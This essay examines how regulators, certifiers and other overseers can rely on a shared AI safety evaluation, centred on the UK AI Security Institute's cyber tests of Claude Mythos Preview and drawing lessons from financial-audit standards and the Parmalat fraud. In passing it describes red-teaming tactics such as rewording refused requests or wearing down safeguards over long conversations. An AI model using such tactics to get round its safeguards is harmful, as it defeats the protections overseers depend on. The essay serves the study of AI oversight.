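# When several overseers can rely on one AI safety evaluation

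## What it means to rely on someone else's evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes and a few outside research groups evaluate some of them as well. Several overseers may want evidence about the same model and end up with the same report. They might include a regulator deciding whether a developer has obeyed the law, a certifier deciding whether to issue a certificate, and a central bank worried about the lenders it supervises. Repeating the test for each of them takes time and money, but if nobody repeats it, each of them trusts work it did not do. Financial auditors, chemical regulators and aviation authorities faced this choice long before AI developers did,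 with mixed results.

A case involving AI arose in the spring of 2026. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and gave it only to a limited set of partners. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had access and tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

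Ministers in London then had to decide whether to warn businesses, and the UK's financial authorities had to decide what to ask of banks. Singapore's government was worse placed. It had no access to the model and was working with partners that did, Tech Wire Asia reported. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model directly. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. At least five bodies therefore had decisions to make about the same developer's model, which had one published test report.

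### What a test answers and what an audit answers

Each of those bodies is an overseer, meaning any body that must reach its own judgment about an AI system or its developer. There will probably be more of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys 136 provisions in AI rules outside the largest powers. Self-assessment is the default, appearing in ninety provisions, but thirty allow an independent third party and another thirty require a national authority to evaluate. If even part of this leads to real testing, a handful of developers will face similar questions from many people.

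The AI Security Institute ran a model evaluation. In red-teaming, a related kind of test, people or programs try to make a model behave dangerously, for instance by rewording a request it has refused or wearing down its safeguards over a long conversation. With both kinds of test, a success is easier for other overseers to rely on than a failure. Nobody needs to repeat the ten attempts to know that Mythos Preview can take over that network. But the model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems, and the institute warned against reading much into this failure because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is similarly cautious about red-teaming. It notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outcomes depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity,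 and that even expert teams may overlook a new line of attack.

A compliance audit instead examines whether a developer follows a law or its own safety rules, and it may involve no testing of the model. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, prefer the word "review" where the rules are voluntary. They say the examiner might use organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews, and sometimes codebases and monitoring systems.

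If such an examiner had visited Anthropic in April 2026, they would have checked whether the company ran the tests that its own safety framework requires, whether the right people signed off on the results, and whether the company kept access as narrow as it had promised. Good answers to all of these would not show whether the model can take over a network, and the institute's result of 3 out of 10 does not show whether anyone at Anthropic broke a rule. A developer can pass a compliance audit with a dangerous model if it faithfully follows a weak framework, or fail one with a harmless model if it skips a test it had promised to run. (Homewood and colleagues leave the quality of the framework to what they call an adequacy review.) An overseer that uses a compliance audit in place of a model evaluation therefore saves no work, because its question about the model is still unanswered.

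### Three uses of one report

Reliance means using another party's work in place of some of one's own. Reading a report as background is not reliance. On 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement, the UK's security minister cited the institute's testing in a general warning to business leaders, *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (Jarvis, 2026). The exact figures mattered little to the warning, and he could have written much the same letter if the model had succeeded in one of ten attempts instead of three.

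An overseer can also use a report to reduce its own testing, but it then needs much more information from the report. Suppose the European Commission's AI Office had obtained access to Mythos Preview that summer. It could have skipped the undefended network and tested whether the model could defeat a well-defended system. The institute could not answer that question because its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. To divide the work this way, the AI Office would have needed to know which version of the model the institute tested, how many attempts it allowed, and how much computation each attempt could use.

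The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, calls this arrangement an abridged pathway. Singapore's health regulator, for example, accepts proof of a trusted foreign approval and a summary of the technical file, provided that the device has essentially the same intended use in both places. The regulator can still ask for more information, and it still makes the decision.

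The strongest way to rely on an evaluation is to accept its conclusion with little or no review. IMDRF calls this recognition when one regulator accepts another's decision, and it first wants evidence that meeting the other regulator's requirements is enough to meet the accepting regulator's own. The accepting regulator is still accountable for the result. How sensible this kind of acceptance is depends partly on the evaluator's competence and objectivity, and on whether anyone repeats a sample of the work. Financial auditors have long had rules about all three. It also depends on whether the two parties are asking the same question, and they often aren't.

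In a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told financial firms to be ready to detect, contain and recover from AI-driven attacks. The FCA is concerned with the resilience of banks, but the institute measured a model's success against a network that nobody was defending. The 3 successes are not enough to conclude that banks are exposed. It would be a worse mistake to feel reassured because the institute reported nothing about defended systems.

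### The case for sharing

Testing is expensive for everyone involved. Ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) come to as many as a billion tokens for one model on one simulation, not counting the labour of building the simulation. Few people can do the work, and the Frontier Model Forum says that experts who combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology are scarce. The developer also pays for managers' time, staff interviews and lawyers to supervise what the reviewer sees, according to Homewood and colleagues, who point out that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is. Because of these fixed costs, five small reviews can easily cost a company more than one large one.

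Access is the tighter limit. Every additional tester could leak a model or the details of its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with a third party. Governments also restrict access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, citing Politico). Within three weeks the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). If even the best-connected foreign tester can lose its place that quickly, most overseers cannot plan on doing their own testing, and many will have to use somebody else's evaluation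 or go without one.

Shared evaluations are also easier to compare. Without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes results hard to compare. An assessor who examines several developers in the same way can rank them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect such a common reference point to be most helpful to organisations with little AI expertise of their own, because it makes checking a supplier cheaper and simpler.

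### What sharing costs in protection

When several overseers rely on the same evaluation, a mistake in it affects all of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when a second team re-runs an evaluation, it often finds subtle but important problems: errors in the first team's setup, biased scoring, or a model that behaves differently after a small change in wording. Overseers will miss these problems if they all accept the first result.

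Some simple arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of three overseers, running its own test, would miss it with probability 0.2. (The figure is an illustration; real miss rates are unknown.) If the tests are independent, so that one overseer's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 1 in 125. If the three share a single test, they all miss whenever that test misses, with probability 0.2, or 1 in 5. Sharing has made a complete miss 25 times as likely.

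Each overseer has a 0.2 chance of missing the danger whether it runs its own test or borrows one, so each can reasonably decide to borrow. The loss appears only when all three are considered together. The calculation also treats the danger as caught if any one overseer finds it, which is right only if that overseer can stop the release alone or tells the others.

But independence is a generous assumption. Testers read the same papers, use similar software and work within similar budgets. The institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving right up to the 100-million-token limit and expected further gains beyond it, so three teams that all stopped at that limit would all understate the model in the same way. Say that half of all misses come from a blind spot common to everyone. For that half of the cases the three tests amount to one test, and for the other half they really are independent.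 The chance that all three miss becomes

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104,

which is about 1 in 10. That is roughly half the risk of the single shared test, in return for three times the work, and thirteen times the risk that the overseers would calculate if they believed their tests to be independent. Adding a fourth test of the same sort, or a tenth, barely helps, because the common blind spot alone contributes 0.1.

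Sharing one evaluation does lose protection, but duplicate tests that use similar methods protect less than they seem to. If the three overseers pooled their money for one deeper test, with a larger budget and defended networks, and cut its miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1, it would slightly outperform three tests that use similar methods. It would still be far worse than three tests that fail for different reasons. Money for a second evaluation is therefore probably best spent on a different method. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods.

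### Chains of reliance

Reliance can also be cascaded, meaning that each party relies on the one before it and few or none look at the original evidence. Suppose a testing institute evaluates a model and finds no serious danger. A regulator in one country reads the institute's full report and clears the model for use in hospitals. A regulator in a second country accepts the first one's clearance, and a certifier there then approves a diagnostic product built on the model because the regulator cleared it. A hospital buying the product sees three approvals, but they all depend on one test, so the chance that everyone has missed a danger is still 0.2.

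Chains like this exist in practice. In the medical-device single-audit programme that IMDRF describes, an auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer once. A group of regulators supervises the auditing organisations and uses their reports, and affiliated regulators can use the reports without taking part in the supervision. In AI the chain usually begins with the model, because so many products run on the same few models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model as well.

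Qualifications tend to get lost when an evaluation passes through a chain of overseers. The institute's sentence about well-defended systems is easy to find in its own report, but a regulator's one-page summary might leave it out, and a certifier working from the summary would not know it existed. Dates get lost in the same way, and they matter a great deal in AI. In mid-May 2026, about a month after its first report, the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds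 and to lapse when those conditions change. An overseer who had read the April report would at least have known which version it described, but someone three links down the chain would have had to wait for two other offices to pass on the newer results.

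## Financial audit: the tests before using another's work

A certifier who works from a regulator's one-page summary may never learn who ran the original test or how well, but a financial auditor has to find out before using someone else's work. An external auditor is an outside firm that gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are right. Often the company's internal auditors, employees who examine its records and controls, have already done some of the same checking. (A control is a routine for catching errors or fraud, such as a rule that a second person must approve every large payment.) Using their work saves time, and *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) sets the conditions for doing so. It is issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors in many countries follow. The external auditor is always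 free to do all the checking itself.

### Whether to use the work at all

The external auditor must first judge whether the internal auditors are objective and competent, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control. If they fail any of these tests, the external auditor may not use their work.

The IAASB defines objectivity as not letting bias, conflicts of interest or pressure from other people override professional judgment. Nobody can observe this directly, so the external auditor checks whom the internal auditors report to, whether they also help run the business they examine, who decides their pay, and whether managers can stop them from passing on their findings. Reporting to management counts as a significant threat unless safeguards, such as direct access to the board, make up for it.

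The auditor assesses the competence of the internal audit team as a whole. The team needs enough people and money for the size of the company, and knowledge of the industry and the accounting rules. A systematic approach means written procedures, supervision, review and proper records, which distinguish internal audit from a company's other checks. For example, a manager who checks invoices every Friday may be honest and know the business well, but without records nobody can tell afterwards which ones he checked.

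The IAASB treats objectivity and competence as matters of degree, and more of either lets the auditor use more of the work. But more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. An AI developer's own testing team, for example, probably knows the model better than any outsider and has more computing power for testing. An overseer applying this rule still could not rely on the team's work if the managers who want to release the model also set the team's pay and decide what it may report. The overseer also could not rely on a university group with no stake in the outcome if the group could run only a tenth of the attempts that the test needs.

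### How much of it to use

Even if the internal auditors pass the tests, the external auditor must do more of the work itself when the work requires more judgment, when the risk of a serious error in the accounts is higher, and when the internal auditors are less objective or competent. The IAASB's examples of internal audit work that the external auditor can use include watching a stock count and tracing transactions through the computer system. The external auditor makes the significant judgments itself, including assessing the risks, deciding whether there has been enough testing, and evaluating important estimates.

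Even when the risk of error in unpaid customer bills is high, an internal auditor supervised by the external auditor may check how long each bill has been overdue. The company's estimate of how much it will never collect depends on judgment, so the external auditor has to assess that estimate rather than leave it to the internal auditor.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview divide in a similar way. Another overseer could accept the result on whether the model took over the simulated company network with modest checks, because that is close to a yes-or-no question. It takes much more judgment to decide whether the model's failure on the industrial simulation reveals anything about industrial systems. Grading whether a model's answer would help a novice make a pathogen also requires a lot of judgment, and the risk is very serious. An auditor's rules would allow the least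 reliance on this grading, although overseers would gain the most from sharing it because few experts can do it.

The IAASB also requires the auditor to consider whether, after all its decisions to use others' work, it is still involved enough to take responsibility for its opinion. Each decision can be sensible, yet together they can leave the auditor with almost no evidence of its own.

### Checking the work, and answering for it

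The external auditor discusses the planned use of the internal auditors' work with them, ideally covering sample sizes and record-keeping, and reads their reports. It must then test the body of work it plans to use. It checks whether the internal auditors planned, supervised and documented the work properly, had enough evidence for their conclusions, and wrote reports that match their results. It can interview them, watch them work, or go through their working papers, which are records of what they did and saw, detailed enough for another expert to check the conclusion.

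The auditor must also re-perform some of the internal auditors' work, repeating it to see whether the result is the same. It need not do so in every area, but the IAASB considers re-performance more persuasive than interviews, observation or reading files. If the checks go badly, the auditor must revisit its earlier view of the internal auditors. It must also record that view, how much of their work it used and why, and how it tested the work.

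The external auditor is solely responsible for its opinion, however much of the evidence came from someone else. That responsibility is the main reason to expect it to take the checks seriously.

### What repeating a sample can find

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about making a pathogen, and graders mark each answer as useful or useless to an attacker. Ten of the grades are wrong. An overseer regrades 20 answers chosen at random. Assume for simplicity that the overseer makes no grading mistakes. How likely is it to find at least one of the wrong grades?

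It is easier to work out the chance of finding none. The first answer it picks has a correct grade with probability 190/200. If so, 189 of the remaining 199 grades are correct, and so on through twenty picks:

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34.

The overseer therefore has a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake. To raise that chance to 95%, it must re-grade 51 answers, a quarter of the test.

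Rare mistakes are much harder to find. If only one of the 200 grades is wrong, re-grading 20 answers has a one in ten chance of finding it, and re-grading 51 has about a one in four chance. A single wrong grade hardly changes the total score, but it matters a great deal if that answer was the only one containing a step the attacker could not have worked out alone.

The IAASB expects auditors to concentrate re-performance where the original work needed the most judgment and where the risk is highest. Suppose 40 of the 200 answers were hard to grade and all ten mistakes are among them. An overseer that draws its whole sample of 20 from those 40 has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of missing every mistake. But if the mistakes are all among the 160 answers that looked easy to grade, it finds none. Taking ten answers from each group gives a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first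 case and 49% in the second, which seems a sensible compromise for an overseer that is unsure where the mistakes are likely to be.

Rechecking a sample of the evaluator's work, however large, will not reveal that the evaluator chose the wrong test. If the 200 questions all came from textbooks, and novices fail at practical steps that textbooks leave out, the overseer could re-grade every answer, agree with every grade, and still know nothing about the danger. Repeating the industrial simulation faithfully would likewise have left the model stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise. To catch this kind of mistake, auditors have to ask whether the internal work is relevant to their own plan and whether it was planned properly.

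When an auditor cannot re-examine the original items, the IAASB's standard lets it examine similar items that the internal auditors had not checked. An overseer could likewise have its own experts write 20 new questions. A very different score on these would suggest that the original questions were too narrow or that the model had seen them in training, though it would not show whether any particular grade was wrong. For AI evaluations, the new questions may well be more useful than the re-grading.

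### The American rules, and what inspectors found

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing listed companies and inspects the auditors. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's controls over financial reporting. It bars the auditor from using the work of people who are low in either competence or objectivity, even if they are high in the other. The auditor's need to do its own work on a control increases with the risk attached to that control.

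The American rule lets auditors use work from more sources than the IAASB's does. Under AS 2201, the auditor can use work by internal auditors, other company staff, and third parties whom management directs. The IAASB allows only the work of an internal audit function, which may be an outside contractor. It has the auditor treat similar checks by anyone else as controls that need testing.

A separate American standard, AS 2605, deals with internal auditors alone. An earlier version, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, counts supervision, audit programmes and the quality of working papers as signs of competence, and has no separate condition about a systematic approach. It also directs the auditor to test some of the internal auditors' work and compare the results. The auditor can test either items the internal auditors examined or similar items they did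 not.

In 2008, PCAOB inspectors examined how audit firms had applied the predecessor of AS 2201 in its first year, including their use of others' work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, summarised the findings in *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5*. According to the summary, many auditors used other people's work properly, and several could have used more of it where the risk was low. But in numerous cases they relied on others more than the risk justified. One example was controls over journal entries, which are a high-risk area because managers can use such entries to get round the normal controls.

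Some auditors did little or nothing to check the competence of the people whose work they used, or did not properly assess their objectivity. This happened particularly with company staff outside internal audit, whose work auditors could not use in this way under the international standard.

Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls* reports that the share of inspected audits with too little evidence for the opinion on internal controls rose from 15% in 2010 to a provisional 22% in 2011. Weak checks on other people's work were only one of several causes, so neither figure measures bad reliance alone, and an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right opinion. But these auditors were trained, had a written rule to follow and knew that inspectors might review their files, and some still skipped the easiest check, which is to ask who did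 the work. Overseers of AI who have no such rule and expect no inspection will probably skip it more often.

The IIA thinks that auditors' assessments of competence and objectivity are too subjective. The IIA's *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605* proposes that the external auditor should instead check that the internal audit team has passed an outside quality assessment, which the IIA's own standards require at least every five years. This would be cheaper and more consistent, and something like it may tempt AI overseers who cannot judge a testing group themselves. It also adds a link to the chain. The auditor would be relying on an assessor's opinion of the people whose work it relies on, that opinion might be nearly five years old, and the IIA lets a self-assessment with independent evaluation serve instead. (The IIA is hardly neutral, since it also wants the rule to mention the certificate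 it awards.)

In an August 2026 letter, the IIA (2026) complained that AS 2605 was still largely in its 2003 form and that the PCAOB had left it off its June list of possible priorities. But the IIA accepts that the external auditor cannot share its responsibility with the internal auditors.

### Auditors of subsidiaries, and Parmalat

A large company may own subsidiaries in dozens of countries, and different firms may audit them. The group auditor, which gives the opinion on the combined accounts, then uses the work of other professional auditors. This is closer to one AI overseer using another's evaluation than anything in ISA 610. The arrangement failed badly at Parmalat, the Italian dairy company.

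Italian law obliged Parmalat to change auditors in 1999, and Deloitte's Italian firm replaced Grant Thornton's as group auditor. Investors alleged that Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm feared the new auditor would discover a fraud, according to Kaplan, the American judge in *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (2009). The two allegedly therefore moved the fictitious transactions to Bonlat, a new Caribbean company that Grant Thornton would keep auditing. Deloitte then relied extensively on what Grant Thornton told it when certifying the group's accounts, according to Storelli in *Corporate Governance Failures* (2005).

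At the end of 2002, Bonlat, a company in the Parmalat group, reported holding €3.95 billion in a Bank of America account. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the account did not exist. According to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the SEC's summary of its fraud charges, Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation when they certified the company's accounts, and the false balance was then included in the group's accounts. It made up nearly all of the €4.2 billion in cash that the group declared.

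Storelli recounts that a three-line fax from the bank revealed the forgery on 9 December 2003. Grant Thornton had asked for it under pressure from the Italian markets regulator. If Deloitte had asked the bank the same question when it audited the 2002 accounts, it would probably have received the same answer.

Deloitte's defence was that Italian law required it to audit only 51% of the group's assets, and that Bonlat was in the other 49%, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor raised Parmalat concerns in 2001*. *EU eyes new regulation after Parmalat*, also in Accountancy Age, explained that the subsidiaries' own auditors would have had sole responsibility for that part. Yet Deloitte's Italian firm had reportedly received warnings about Bonlat from within its own international network as early as March 2001. But the firm did refuse to certify Parmalat's statements in October 2003, and Storelli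 writes that this refusal eventually led to the discovery of the fraud.

Cash in a bank can seem safe to take on trust, and the earlier version of AS 2605 gave the existence of cash as an example of a matter where the risk might be low. However, the PCAOB had in mind less material amounts than most of a company's money.

The sampling example assumed that the ten mistakes fell at random. At Parmalat, if the investors were right, people put the fraud where they expected the group auditor not to look. Re-grading 20 answers gives a 66% chance of success only if nobody can predict or influence which 20 the overseer will pick. The IAASB warns external auditors not to let internal auditors determine unannounced procedures, presumably for this reason. A developer that knows which tests an overseer always accepts from elsewhere would know where a weakness was least likely to be found.

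The European Commission responded in March 2004 by calling it unacceptable for group auditors to concern themselves with only parts of a group, in a text published on the accounting site IAS Plus. Its proposal, also on IAS Plus, would require the group auditor to review and document the other auditors' work. The European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) then gave the group auditor full responsibility for the report on the combined accounts.

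The current international standard on group audits, ISA 600 (Revised), makes the group auditor responsible for directing and supervising the subsidiaries' auditors and for reviewing their work. American rules also allow an auditor to divide responsibility for an audit with another firm. An SEC notice describes rules the PCAOB adopted in June 2022 that cover both this option and the supervision of other auditors. AI overseers might find it easier to divide responsibility, because a regulator in one country can seldom direct a testing institute in another. But someone would still have to take responsibility for anything that neither part covered.

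### Where the comparison with AI weakens

ISA 610 covers a company's internal auditors, so its nearest equivalent in AI is an overseer using a developer's own tests. A government institute or an outside research group has less reason to please the developer. But it may still depend on the developer for access, so an overseer should ask who can take that access away.

An external auditor also works inside the same company as the internal auditors and can question them or open their files. An overseer abroad may have only the published report, which it can read but can't use to test any of the work. (Accountants have a separate kind of report for work that many auditors will use.) Testing can also become harder with time, because last year's model may no longer be running anywhere, whereas last year's invoices are still on file. If evaluators keep complete records of a model's answers, somebody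 can at least grade them again later.

The largest difference from AI safety is that accountants have settled criteria. Under AS 2201, the auditor should judge a company's controls using the same recognised framework as its management, so that any disagreement between them is about the facts or how to apply an agreed rule. AI safety has nothing as settled for deciding how much help to a novice is dangerous, or how many successes in ten attempts are too many. Even the sampling example, in which ten of the grades were wrong, depends on there being an answer key. Two competent biologists could grade the same answer differently without either making a mistake, and some AI laws that give auditors formal duties do not remove that problem. Overseers who want to re-grade each other's samples would first have to agree on a written grading guide and find out how often their own experts disagree when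 using it.

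## Service-organisation reports: one examination for many auditors

An auditor following ISA 610 can question a company's internal auditors directly. That is impractical when the company outsources its payroll to a firm with thousands of other clients. Each client's auditor needs to know whether the firm calculates wages correctly, but the firm could hardly do its work if thousands of auditors visited every year. So one auditor examines the firm and writes a report for all the others. Accountants designed this report for sharing, which makes it a better model for a shared AI evaluation than internal audit is.

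In accountants' terms, the payroll firm is a service organisation, the auditor who examines it is the service auditor, and each client's own auditor is a user auditor. The international standard for these examinations, ISAE 3402, covers controls likely to be relevant to the clients' financial reporting, according to the IAASB's *Staff Overview*. The full text is in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). The service organisation asks for the report. The service auditor must be independent of the service organisation but need not be independent of every client.

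American accountants issue System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains the two common types. A SOC 1 report covers much the same subjects as an ISAE 3402 report. A SOC 2 report covers how a company such as a cloud provider looks after its customers' data and systems, and can address security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

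Amy Pawlicki is a vice president of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, she stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certificate. It may cover one of the five subjects or all of them, so two companies that both "have a SOC 2" may have gone through different examinations, and a customer has to read the report to find out what was examined.

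The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026) says that banking supervisors and data-protection authorities, as well as auditors, now treat SOC reports as evidence that a company's controls are adequate. KPMG, another accounting firm, writes that SOC 1 reports often replace the tests that financial auditors used to run on clients' in-house accounting systems. If such a report is wrong, there may be no other tests to expose the mistake.

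### What makes the report reusable

The report begins with a description of the system, which the service organisation writes and the service auditor checks. It covers the services, the procedures and records behind them, and the control objectives, which are what the controls are meant to achieve. One objective might be that the firm pays only people who still work for the client. Because the description is for a broad range of readers, it may omit something that matters to one of them. It may also leave out details that a reader could use to defeat the controls. AI evaluators have a similar problem in deciding how much detail to give about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

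The service organisation often chooses the control objectives itself and could pick ones that make it look good, so the service auditor must judge whether they are reasonable. The service organisation also cannot remove an objective partway through the examination to avoid a likely bad result. If an AI developer could withdraw a test after seeing the early results, it could get a clean report on almost any model.

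A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, ordinarily at least six months. Suppose the payroll firm has a rule that a second person must approve every change to an employee's bank details. For a type 1 report dated 31 March, the service auditor confirms that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether people did follow it. According to the text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, a type 1 report provides no assurance that the firm achieved its objectives. An outside review of an AI developer's written safety framework has the same limit if the reviewer never looks at what the staff did.

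Good results in earlier years do not allow the service auditor to test less this year. Automated controls are a partial exception. A program does the same thing each time, so one check may be evidence for the whole period if the firm also has good controls over changes to the program. By the same reasoning, an evaluation of an AI model might stay valid for a long time, but only if the developer left the model and its safeguards unchanged, which developers rarely do. The service auditor has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, which must include a warning about projecting its results into the future.

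For each test, a type 2 report also states which control the auditor tested, how, and whether the auditor looked at every case or a sample. If the auditor found exceptions, the report gives their number and nature and the size of the sample, even when the auditor concluded that the firm met the objective.

Auditors normally leave out matters too small to affect a reader's decisions, but a service auditor can't, because they don't know every client's circumstances. For example, the auditor might check 40 people who left their jobs and find that the payroll firm kept paying two of them for an extra month. A law firm with a stable staff of 30 may not care, but a company that hires 5,000 people each summer and lets them go each autumn probably will.

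The sample size matters too. Two failures in 40 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 15%, while two in 400 are compatible with a rate of no more than about 1.6%. (At those rates, the chance of seeing two or fewer failures is 5%.) A reader who knew only that there were "two late removals" could not tell these situations apart.

AI evaluators should probably copy this rule from ISAE 3402 first, because if an evaluator reports only that it found no serious danger, it has decided for every overseer what counts as serious.

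A report can treat subcontractors in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the service auditor examines the subcontractor's controls as well. This is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. Under the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor's service but leaves out its controls. The service auditor still examines how the payroll firm monitors the subcontractor, but that monitoring may include reading a report by the subcontractor's auditor. This is cascaded reliance, but here the report must at least disclose it.

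Lastly, some controls work only if the client has controls of its own. The payroll firm, for example, cannot stop paying an employee who has left unless the client reports the departure. The report lists these client-side controls, called complementary user entity controls, and states that the service auditor has not evaluated them.

### What the user auditor still has to do

ISA 402 sets out the user auditor's duties. National bodies publish their own editions, including HKICPA's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* (2009) in Hong Kong and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 402* (2025) in Britain. The user auditor must first be satisfied that the service auditor is competent and independent of the service organisation, and that it worked to an adequate standard. Unlike ISA 610, ISA 402 does not require the user auditor to re-perform any of the other auditor's tests.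 If thousands of auditors each re-performed samples at the payroll firm, it would again face the repeated examinations that the report was meant to replace.

The user auditor then has to check that the tests concern the services its client uses and that the report covers the right period. If the client's financial year ends in December and the report stops in September, the auditor needs other evidence about the last three months. It might ask what has changed at the payroll firm since September, or do some testing of its own.

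The user auditor must also check whether the client does what the report assumes, such as announcing departures within a week, because nobody else will. Ciferi, a guide to the standard, points out that a carved-out subcontractor also needs separate consideration. If the user auditor cannot fill an important gap, it cannot give the client's accounts a clean opinion. When it does give a clean opinion, it normally may not mention the service auditor's work, because a reader might think the two share responsibility.

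### One report, two clients

A hypothetical payroll firm works for a bakery chain and a builder. It calculates wages itself and uses a payments company to send the money to employees' bank accounts. Its type 2 report covers January to December 2026, both clients' financial year. The service auditor is competent and independent and found no exceptions. The report carves out the payments company.

The bakery chain uses the firm only to calculate wages. Each month the bakery receives a list of wages, checks the total and pays its staff from its own bank account. The bakery's auditor reads the report, confirms that the bakery checks the totals and tells the firm when staff leave, and then does less of its own testing of the wage calculations. The carve-out makes no difference, because none of the bakery's money goes through the payments company.

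The builder has the firm pay its staff directly, and £6 million a year passes through the payments company. The builder's auditor gets the same assurance about the calculations from the report, but learns nothing about whether the money reached the right people. Someone at the payments company could have redirected wages to another account without breaking any control the service auditor tested.

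The builder's auditor could ask for a type 2 report on the payments company and repeat the same checks, starting with who wrote it. That report might carve out another company. The auditor could instead take a sample of employees and trace each payment from the payroll records to a bank account that the builder knows belongs to the employee. This takes more work, but it does not depend on another auditor.

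The report is sound in both cases, and a quality mark could not have shown which auditor it was enough for. An evaluation of an AI product might carve out the underlying model in the same way. That evaluation could be enough for an overseer that has good evidence about the model from elsewhere, but not for one that has none.

### Cheap reports and near-copies

SOC 2 reports have become popular enough to attract dozens of software companies, which the Journal of Accountancy calls tool vendors. Their software saves everyone time by collecting evidence from a client's systems automatically. But the Journal reports that some vendors promise compliance within weeks or even hours and pass their clients to small accounting firms in their networks, since most vendors cannot sign the reports themselves. Pawlicki speaks of "exceedingly low flat-rate prices". Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA working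 group on SOC 2, says mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on their fees.

Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, says that some firms issue reports that are identical apart from the client's logo. He and Linton work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals, and neither gives figures on how common bad reports are. Pawlicki thinks that most companies hire credible accountants.

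The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* nevertheless describes a change the AICPA made in May 2026 to its guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Under the guidance, a firm's work does not meet professional standards if its SOC 2 reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because it has not adapted them to each client. Reading a single file is often not enough to discover this, so where the risk looks high, reviewers may compare several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

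Cheap reports sell because the company under examination chooses the auditor, and many companies want a SOC 2 report mainly because a contract with a business partner requires one. If the partner files the report without reading it, a bad report serves the company as well as a good one. Accountants' complaints suggest that this happens, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many recipients read the reports. Even a careful partner may not recognise a report written from a template, because it usually receives only one report from each supplier. It could still notice controls that make no sense for the supplier's business.

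Tool vendors can also threaten an auditor's objectivity. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* gives examples, such as a vendor that sets the examination fee or deadline, supplies a large share of the auditor's clients, or charges the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor with no ties to the service organisation may still be afraid of upsetting the vendor, and a user auditor that checks only for independence from the service organisation would miss this. An AI overseer should likewise ask who brings an evaluator its work, as well as who pays for the evaluation.

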